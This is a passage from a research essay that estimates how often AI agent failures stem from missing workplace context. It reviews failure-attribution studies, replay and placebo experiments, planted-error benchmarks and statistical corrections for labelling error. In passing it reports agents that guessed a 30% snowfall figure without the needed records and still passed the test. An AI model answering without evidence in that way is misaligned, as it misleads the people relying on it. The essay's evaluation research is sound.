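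In the other 11 runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the humans did. The agents had usually repaired the error the humans marked, and a different error caused the failure.

An annotator who marks a step after the one where the agent first went wrong can miss that the cause was missing context. Suppose the shop's agent had written "all orders count" in its plan and added up the orders three steps later. An annotator who marked the addition might call it a calculation error, although the agent added correctly and went wrong because it lacked the rule about "H".

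All of this depends on how one language model, Claude, read the runs. The researchers have no data on its agreement with human annotators, and they say that the kind of origin was among the hardest things to label. Claude read 96 runs, one of which turned out to have a correct answer, and rated its confidence as high for only 38. The researchers didn't re-run anything, so they can't show that fixing an origin would have made a run succeed. None of the tasks involved human colleagues, which leaves little room for private context.

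### A crash that the labels don't record

The study's firmest result comes from a simple text search of all 184 Who&When logs. Of the 58 runs by Magentic-One, the dataset's hand-crafted team of agents, 26 ended because the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that plans and delegates the work. In 25 of these, the experiment's software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators attributed 4 of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and 21 to another agent, mostly the web-browsing one.

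Some of these labels may identify real mistakes, since an agent could have gone wrong before the crash, and nothing shows that the runs would have succeeded without it. But the Who&When annotators had to name an agent and a step, so they couldn't record that the surrounding software had failed. The *AgentRx* codebook has a category for safety filters, which its annotators chose for about a fifth of the runs they took from the same 58.

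It is also hard to say whether the agents in the crashed runs lacked information, because the crash stopped them from looking any further.

### Changing one step and running on

A counterfactual test checks a label by changing the step it blames:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's history to the point just before that step.
2. Replace the step with a corrected one.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own.
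4. Repeat this with the original step left in place, and compare the results.

In the shop example, the replacement at step 3 would make the script leave out orders marked "H". The agent would almost certainly then save the right total, which would confirm that step 3 decided the outcome. But the same correction would work whether the rule had been in the request, in notes.txt or known only to the bookkeeper, so the test can't show whether the agent lacked a fact.

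Wang and colleagues applied the first three steps to 30 randomly chosen runs from their 102 coding failures. The annotators wrote a corrected thought or code edit without looking at the reference solution, and the agent then succeeded in all 30. With a sample of 30, up to about a tenth of the labels could still fail the test. Wang and colleagues didn't report how often the agents succeeded when rerun with the original step left in place, but luck could explain 30 successes only if these agents nearly always succeeded on a second try.

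They acknowledge that the result doesn't prove that the marked step was the only cause. It also doesn't show that the step was the earliest decisive one, since correcting an earlier step might also have worked. An annotator who has studied a failure may also put a fact the agent lacked into the corrected plan. If so, the plan's success doesn't show whether the original failure came from bad reasoning or missing knowledge.

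### How much changes on a second try

Luan and colleagues restarted their 536 failed web tasks from the beginning without any correction, with up to three attempts each. At least one attempt succeeded for 6.9% of the tasks. In a separate comparison, a rerun reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, so roughly a quarter of reruns must have failed in a different way. A failure label therefore describes one run and may not fit the agent's next attempt at the same task.

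Successes were even less stable. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Unless a website had changed in the meantime, missing private context can't explain these failures, because the same agent had already completed the task with the same tools and instructions. These are probably some of the easier tasks, but the result fits Greenblatt's view that agents often fail even when they have everything they need.

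They also tested interventions targeted at specific problems. A language model and a set of fixed rules checked each run for symptoms such as a broken constraint or pointless repetition. When a symptom was detected, the system restored the run to that point and added an instruction describing the problem. One such intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures. Without the instruction, intervening at a random point repaired 3.7%, and intervening at the last point repaired 1.3%. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing a better point from the benefit of the instruction.

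The advice came from the run's own record, so these 108 repaired runs apparently didn't need a fact from outside it. It is unclear why the other 80% weren't repaired. The agent may have lacked a fact, or the advice may have been poor. All the runs used DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a stronger model might recover more often.

A failure can disappear on a rerun even though the evidence is still missing. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages they extracted didn't contain the weather records. With two kinds of feedback, they correctly said that they couldn't determine the answer. In a plain rerun, still without the records, they answered 30%, admitting that they were relying on general historical patterns, and that answer passed the test.

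### Comparing a repair with a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes a placebo comparison, which the other tests lack. Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online retailer and collected 62 failures by small models, keeping only those that usually recurred when the agent tried again. Thirteen leading models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and, as the placebo, five times from its original action at the same step.

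The replacements proposed by Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo (95% interval 40 to 63), but the differences between the 13 models could be due to chance. For five of the failures, no model's proposed replacement repaired any of the continuations.

A study that restarts runs without a placebo at the same step could credit its repairs with many recoveries that would have happened anyway. The placebo, which restarts the agent with its original action, succeeded 27.7% of the time from a random step but only about 4.5% of the time from the steps Grok 4.7 chose.

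In the experiment, replacements that made the agent read something it had skipped raised success by 41.1 points, and those that redid the faulty action directly raised it by 46.5. The two groups cover different failures, so we shouldn't read much into the gap. But many failures could be fixed by making the agent read what it had skipped, which suggests that they came from information the agent could have found but didn't look for.

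Some of these facts resemble workplace knowledge. For example, a memo with an unremarkable title changes the promised delivery dates during a strike. An employee who had worked through the strike would probably know about the change, so some of these failures may belong in the wide share. They don't count towards the narrow share, because the agent could open the memo.

### Why several steps can each change the outcome

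Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Reading the policy at step 5 could have saved the run, and so could issuing the right amount at step 40. The first repair suggests that the agent didn't look up information it needed, while the second makes the failure look like a calculation error. To classify the failure correctly, an annotator who marks step 40 has to ask what the agent didn't know at that point, as well as which action would have fixed it.

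Something similar happened in one of their actual runs. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed these changes to the 44-step run:

| Step | Replacement | Models proposing it | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a corrected email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
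| 43 | Send a corrected email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Change the amount of a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Either correcting the email or looking up an order nine steps earlier could save the run. Five tries are too few to compare the two repairs precisely, but this run probably doesn't have a single correct label.

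*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) searched for such steps in 1,299 failed runs on mathematics, programming, web research and medical questions. A model proposed up to three replacements for each step. In 555 runs (42.7%), at least one replacement turned the failure into a success, and in most of these there were only one or two steps whose replacement worked. This is more encouraging for the practice of giving each run one label. However, *CausalFlow* executed the changed runs only for the programming tasks, which account for 201 of the 555. For the others, a model predicted the outcome.

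The repair rate was lowest, at 21.9%, on difficult web research questions, where many failures happened because the search hadn't found the necessary information. A better step often can't help if neither the agent nor the model proposing the repair has the missing fact. Such tests therefore probably undercount failures caused by missing private context. A model that read the shop's trajectory would have no more reason than the original agent to leave out the "H" orders, so it would probably never propose the repair that works.

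Some runs fail even though no step made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failures on τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. The agent had made success impossible in only 66 of the failures (11.1%). In the rest, it stopped while the goal was still achievable, often by passing the customer to a human.

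For these failures, Naagarajan and Streif's label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Choosing the last step therefore matched 67% to 96% of the labels, depending on the data. For failures with a confirmed point of no return, choosing the last step did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif's standard is stricter than the one in Who&When because it excludes mistakes the agent could still undo. But if an agent gives up because it lacks a fact, marking its final step won't identify the missing fact.

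### Planting a known error

Researchers can avoid guessing the cause of a failure by creating the failure themselves. Who&When Pro did this with 18 kinds of error and, according to *ReCast*, kept a run only if the planted error turned its success into a failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) explains that Who&When Pro planted errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. In one planted error, a household agent decides to use a CD instead of a cellphone. An earlier project, *AgenTracer* (2025), planted faults in successful runs and also corrected steps in failed ones, producing over 2,000 labelled examples.

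Planting an error makes it much clearer where it entered the run, although *DeFA* (2026) notes that some Who&When Pro runs still have several acceptable answers. The bigger concern is that planted errors may not look like natural ones.

Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on the words in an agent's reasoning. It scored each step separately, so it couldn't compare a claim with what had happened earlier. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent and in 95% of another agent's 3,276 runs. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 59% of the errors in the 311 runs. The planted steps apparently contain wording that distinguishes them from other steps.

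Results on AFTraj, which has both planted and natural errors, suggest that this skill doesn't transfer to natural errors. A similar word-based classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The two groups have different mixes of tasks, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, the high accuracy of the best methods on Who&When Pro may not predict how well they diagnose ordinary failures.

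Who&When Pro has a more basic limitation for studying missing context. Every run in it originally succeeded, so the agent must have had access to the information it needed. A method could identify every planted error without being tested on a failure caused by missing context, such as a rule that only a colleague knew.

### A fact the model already had

To find out whether an agent lacked a fact, researchers would have to compare the effect of supplying that fact with the effect of a general reminder to check the plan. If only the fact helped, the agent probably lacked it. If the reminder worked as well, the agent could probably have recalled or found the fact by itself. Liu and colleagues came close to this comparison in their study of bug repair, although their aim was to improve agents.

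One of their failures was django-11239, the Django task described earlier, in which the agent passed security settings to PostgreSQL's psql program incorrectly. The annotators labelled this "insufficient domain knowledge", which was reasonable given the trajectory, since nothing in the surrounding code explained how psql takes these settings.

Liu and colleagues then added a second agent as a reviewer. The first agent had to explain its plan to the reviewer before changing the code, and the reviewer periodically checked its progress. Both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first agent again proposed command-line arguments. The reviewer replied that psql required environment variables, such as PGSSLMODE, and the first agent then solved the task.

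So the model had apparently learned the fact but failed to recall it when it was needed. The original label correctly describes what was missing from the agent's input, but not what the model had learned. The case stays in the same class under the sorting rule. But a second look by the same model, with no experience of the project, was enough to prevent the failure, so the case is weak support for Patel.

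The reviewer may have got the answer from its prompt, however. The prompt explained every failure mode in the taxonomy, which Liu and colleagues had developed from these same failures. Their paper uses the psql case to illustrate "insufficient domain knowledge", and the prompt may have done the same. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet the question without that prompt would show whether the model knows the answer on its own.

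The pair solved 24 of the 108 issues that the original agent had failed to solve. A single agent using the newer Claude 4 Sonnet solved only 7. Liu and colleagues don't report plain reruns of the original agent, so some of the 24 may have been lucky second tries. That makes it less clear how much the reviewer helped, but it matters less for the question of missing context, because a lucky second try also succeeds without new facts. Unless the prompt gave answers away, at least 22% of these issues could be solved without knowledge from outside the model and the task.

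### Giving agents the project's own notes

Many software projects now keep a file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the project's structure, conventions and commands for coding agents. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether agents given this information succeed at tasks they otherwise fail.

The study used 17 tasks from three Python projects, taken from changes the developers had accepted. Codex attempted all 17 and Claude Code attempted 15, with each task run three times in each of three conditions. The table gives the success rates over 288 runs.

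| Information supplied | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No project notes | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md file in the input | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes by topic, to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The notes made no measurable difference. Khatri estimates that any effect is below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. But the study is small, and Khatri calculates that it would miss a 30-point improvement 43% of the time.

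To explain the result, Khatri examined runs that had failed only one to four tests, but describes just four such tasks:

- The agent built a complicated optimization but introduced a bug.
- It retried after a login token had failed, when the task required renewing the token in advance.
- It knew the rule for rejecting certain inputs but connected the check wrongly.
- It couldn't work out how one condition in the code narrowed the possible types of a value.

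Khatri concludes that these agents lacked implementation skill rather than facts about the project. To check this, Khatri reran the second and third tasks under all three conditions, for a total of 36 runs. Codex failed all 18 of its runs. Claude Code never solved the task about rejecting inputs. It solved the token task in two of three runs without notes, one of three with the full file, and none of three with the notes by topic.

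Claude Code solved the token task twice without any notes, so it could evidently work out what was required without the private context a maintainer might have, such as a preference for renewing tokens early. The task about rejecting inputs is more doubtful. Khatri says the missing information was the "exact behavioral specification", which might mean that the tests checked for something that wasn't in the task description. There are only four tasks, labelled on one person's judgement, so even one different label would change the results considerably.

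The notes also contained far less than six months of experience would teach. The three files had between 248 and 1,236 words of general guidance and weren't written with these tasks in mind. Khatri acknowledges that a specific fact the agent couldn't infer might still help.

One note did change how an agent worked. The file for opshin, a compiler, included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt, compared with 3.7 without the warning, and its attempts took about a quarter less time. This result comes from only five tasks and could be chance, but it matches the studies of agent memory, in which experience saved effort more reliably than it prevented failure.

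## Estimating the share and its margin of error

Applying the sorting rule to the published labels gives a range for each study. In the table, "close to 0" means the study's design made it almost impossible for missing private context to cause a failure. "Not derivable" means the published categories mix the relevant failures with others.

| Study | Unit counted | Sample | Narrow share | Wide share (upper limit) |
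|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Labels | 1,642 trajectories | Not derivable | Not derivable |
| *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | Failed runs | 95 | 0–39% | 39% |
| *AgentRx* | Failed runs | 170 | 0–12% | Not derivable |
| Jiang and colleagues | Failed runs | 30 in each of two environments | Not derivable | 27% and 37% |
| Liu and colleagues | Failures or issues (unclear) | 342 failures in 150 issues | Close to 0 | 25–35% |
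| Zhao and colleagues | Failed runs | 1,184 | Close to 0 | 24–55% |
| Xu and colleagues | Failed runs | 600 for each of three models | Not derivable | Not derivable (public facts alone: 5–8%) |
| Feng and colleagues | Failed runs | 263 | Low | Not derivable |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Labels | 287 failed runs | Close to 0 | 26% |
| Tang and colleagues | Corrections by developers | 16,118 | 0–27% | 53% |

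The wide shares count every failure in any category that experience might have affected, so they are generous. For example, the 39% for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes all fabrications, tool faults, external faults and defective briefs, though probably few of these had anything to do with workplace knowledge. The table omits Who&When, which has no failure categories, and TRAIL, which has no category for an unknown workplace rule.

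Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they count different things and some runs appear in more than one dataset. The margin of error for each figure is also usually larger than the sample size suggests.

### Sampling error

If researchers drew a new sample of failures, they would get a slightly different percentage. For a share p among n independent failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Knowledge gaps make up 24.0% of the 1,184 failures in Zhao and colleagues' study, so the margin of error is ±2.4 points. The 25% share in Liu and colleagues' sample of 150 issues has a margin of ±7 points.

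The margin of ±2.4 points is a minimum, because the runs are not independent. They come from 89 tasks, each attempted by 21 combinations of model and scaffold, so one task that requires an obscure fact can produce many knowledge-gap failures. If every failure on a task had the same cause, the 1,184 runs would give about as much information as 89 independent ones, and the margin would be about ±9 points. The real margin is probably between the two.

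This margin also doesn't account for the choice of agents. Errors involving misused information made up from 44% to 80% of failures across the 21 combinations, so a different selection of models could change the other categories' shares by much more than 2.4 points.

In the largest study, sampling error matters less than labeling error, which a bigger sample would not reduce. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of 26.9% of 16,118 corrections, with a sampling margin of only ±0.7 points. But GPT-5.4's cause labels matched those two researchers had agreed on for just 72% of the 100 corrections checked. Before discussion, the two researchers had given identical cause labels in only 65% of cases.

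### Labelling error

Annotators can miss failures that missing knowledge caused, and they can blame missing knowledge for failures that had another cause. Sensitivity is the fraction of true cases that they label correctly. Specificity is the fraction of other failures that they correctly leave out. The observed share combines correct and false labels:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

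Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, named after the authors of a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 failures come from missing knowledge. With a sensitivity of 0.8, annotators find 160 of them. With a specificity of 0.9, they also wrongly add 80 of the other 800. They report 240 cases, or 24%, although the true share is 20%. If specificity is 0.8 instead, the same 24% corresponds to a true share of about 7%, and most of the 240 labels are wrong.

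The table shows the true share behind an observed 24% for several error rates.

| | Specificity 0.8 | Specificity 0.9 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.6 | 10% | 28% | 35% | 40% |
| Sensitivity 0.8 | 7% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Sensitivity 0.95 | 5% | 16% | 21% | 25% |

These error rates are assumptions. None of the studies compared here measured error rates for distinguishing missing knowledge from other causes, so we can't say which cell applies to Zhao and colleagues' 24.0%.

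Specificity matters most when the true share is small, as the narrow share may well be. If private context causes 5% of failures, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 would produce an observed share of almost 9%, and more than half of the failures counted in it would be mislabeled.

Cemri and colleagues' check of o1 comes closest to measuring an error rate. It implies a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of about 0.97, averaged over all 14 failure modes. If these averages hold for "fail to ask for clarification", the formula corrects that mode's estimated share from 14% of runs to 15%, because the missed cases and the false ones nearly cancel out.

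Agreement between annotators can't replace these error rates. Zhao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for root causes, a figure the section on agreement wrongly treated as unknown. In the worst case, both annotators found a knowledge gap in 17% of runs and at least one did in 31%. But if we treat either annotator as correct and use the formula to adjust the other's labels, we get 24% again. Measuring the error rates requires better evidence than the original annotators had, such as an interview with someone who knows the workplace.

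### What the correction costs

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a smaller group of cases labelled by both people and the model. Their margin of error includes the uncertainty in these rates as well as ordinary sampling error. They tested the method on human votes about which of two chatbot answers was better. The corrected estimates had much less bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true figure in 95–99% of trials.

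The correction would add considerable uncertainty to a share based on failure labels. Suppose researchers check 100 true cases of missing knowledge and 100 other failures, and find a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected share for the 1,184 runs is then 20%, and Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives it a margin of about ±8 points, compared with ±2.4 points for the uncorrected 24%. If the specificity were 0.8, the corrected share would be 7% ± 13 points, a range that includes zero.

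Researchers can narrow the margin slightly by choosing a better mix of calibration cases. In the first example, checking about 140 failures with other causes and 60 true cases reduces the margin from 7.9 to 7.3 points. A calibration set with very few negative cases can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented film and product recommendations, one specificity estimate relied on three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero.

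Having experts label a random sample may be better than using their labels to correct a model's. If the true share is 20%, 200 expert labels give a margin of error of ±5.5 points, which is narrower than the margin from using the same number to correct a model's labels. Lee and colleagues found something similar for the chatbot votes, where no model they tested was accurate enough to beat using the human labels directly. They did find a case on an easier benchmark where the model was worth using.

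The correction can also reverse a comparison between agents if it uses one agent's error rates for another, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. When one model graded two sets of biology answers, its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one set and 1.38 for the other. A sum of 1 means that the grades carry no information. On these questions, a correction that used the same error rates for both of the models being compared could favour the weaker one with high confidence.

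The same could happen with failure labels. Suppose that missing knowledge causes 20% of failures for both an old agent and a new one. The new agent explains its mistakes more persuasively, so annotators more often mistake its bad reasoning for a missing fact, and specificity drops from 0.9 to 0.8. The observed share rises from 24% to 32%. Correcting both figures with the old agent's rates gives 20% and 31%, even though the true share is 20% for both agents.

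An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' share on the calibration runs and adjusts it for how much more or less often the model uses the label on the remaining runs than on those runs. Fiedler found it more stable when the model's labels were poor. But it needs expert labels for each agent, and Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if missing knowledge is more common in the calibration runs than in the rest. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows for that difference as long as the model's error rates stay the same.

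### When the models change

Even a perfectly measured share can rise without any increase in failures from missing knowledge. Take the approximate causes that Liu and colleagues found for bug repair, and suppose that a better model makes half as many reasoning errors on the same tasks:

| Cause | Failures before | Share before | Failures after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reasoning | 65 | 65% | 32.5 | 48% |
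| Missing knowledge | 25 | 25% | 25 | 37% |
| Environment | 10 | 10% | 10 | 15% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 67.5 | 100% |

The share of failures from missing knowledge rises from 25% to 37%, although the same 25 tasks fail for that reason. Patel's argument implies this pattern, which would make missing knowledge more important relative to other causes but wouldn't show that agents had become worse at coping without context.

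The share could also fall. A better model may recall more public facts and look up more of the ones it doesn't know. If that cut the knowledge failures from 25 to 10 while reasoning errors halved, the share would be 19%.

Studies can avoid this confusion by also reporting failures per 100 attempted tasks. In Tang and colleagues' data, for example, the share of broken constraints rose while corrections as a whole became less frequent, so we can't tell from the share alone whether agents broke constraints more or less often per message.

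### How much learning would fix

Learning would not fix every failure that comes from missing knowledge, because a run can have two independent causes, each enough to make it fail. Claude judged that 34 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* had a second fault that affected the final result independently of the first. The second fault arose in the run itself in 26 of these and in the surrounding software in the other 8.

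Suppose 24 of 100 failures come from missing knowledge, and second faults are as common among them as in that study. If the missing knowledge were supplied, about 9 of the 24 runs would still fail because of a second fault. The other 15 could continue, but might go wrong at a later step that the original run never reached. If half of them did, only 7 or 8 of the original 100 failures would become successes.

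Some labelling rules hide this problem. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests agents on laboratory experiments, annotators choose the earlier of two causes if it was enough to cause the failure, so the percentages omit the later one. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that research questions online, excludes runs with several independent errors of similar importance, which is one of several reasons it dropped 431 of its 1,674 failed runs. Feng and colleagues instead give each failure one primary label and add secondary labels for testing and repair problems that have their own evidence. This is better for estimating what a fix would achieve.

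Learning could also fix failures with a different label, such as the pylint failure that Liu and colleagues attribute to flawed reasoning. The fixable share could therefore be higher than the labelled share, but I think it is more likely to be lower.

One reason is that agents are not very good at learning from their failures. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of tasks that the same model had already failed three times. After each new failure, the agent could update its notes, its written skills or its scaffold, without being told what had gone wrong. The researchers tested three learning methods and ten models on household tasks, customer service, online shopping and web navigation. The updates often helped agents complete the tasks they had just failed, but rarely improved results on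 new ones, even in a longer series of 800 household tasks.

Many of the lessons were wrong. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 25% to 39% of the updates that the researchers reviewed misidentified the cause of the failure, depending on the environment. Even when the researchers kept only lessons they had verified by hand, in four of five set-ups performance on new tasks was no better than with no lessons. The verified lessons were too closely tied to the original task.

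This is a harsh test of Patel's idea, because a new employee also learns from colleagues and from work that goes well. Agents that learned from successful runs improved much more on new tasks. The tasks also contained few of the stable, unwritten rules that make experience in one workplace valuable. A rule such as "leave out orders marked H" should be much easier to reuse than a general lesson about how to search. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that an agent would learn every fact it had a chance to.

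### A study that would measure the share

A study of missing context would need access to real workplaces and permission to repeat some of the work in a safe copy. It could follow this protocol:

1. **Sample ordinary work.** Choose tasks at random from several workplaces, without removing vague requests or adding missing details. Record every attempt, including the successes, with the agent's full input and a copy of the files and systems it could reach.
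2. **Find the missing fact.** Two annotators independently name the fact or requirement that would have prevented each failure, then apply the sorting rule. They also label any other independent cause, and they keep "unknown" as an answer.
3. **Ask the people who work there.** Soon after the failure, find out where the fact was and whether the agent could have got it in time. Ask whether a colleague with six months in the job would have known it.
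4. **Measure the labelling errors.** Experts with access to the workplace check a random sample of labels for each agent, including failures that the annotators attributed to other causes. They should not see the original label. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form showed people the model's verdict, which the paper acknowledges may have pulled their answers towards it.
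5. **Test the cause.** Restart each failed run just before the error, several times with the missing fact, several times with a general reminder to check the plan, and several times unchanged.
6. **Test the learning.** Give later tasks from the same workplaces to a fresh agent and to one that has kept what it learned there. The difference in failures per 100 tasks is the effect of learning, including any harm from outdated notes.
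7. **Calculate an honest margin.** Resample whole workplaces instead of single runs, and let the error rates vary too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does something similar for reviews of scientific papers, resampling 82 papers with all their reviews 10,000 times and drawing new error rates each time.

If the narrow share is about 5%, measuring it to within 2 percentage points would take a sample of roughly 460 independent failures, and perhaps twice as many if failures within a workplace tend to have the same cause. Who&When required 27 minutes of labeling per run. At that rate, two annotators who each labeled all 460 failures would need a little over 400 hours in total, not counting any interviews or re-runs.
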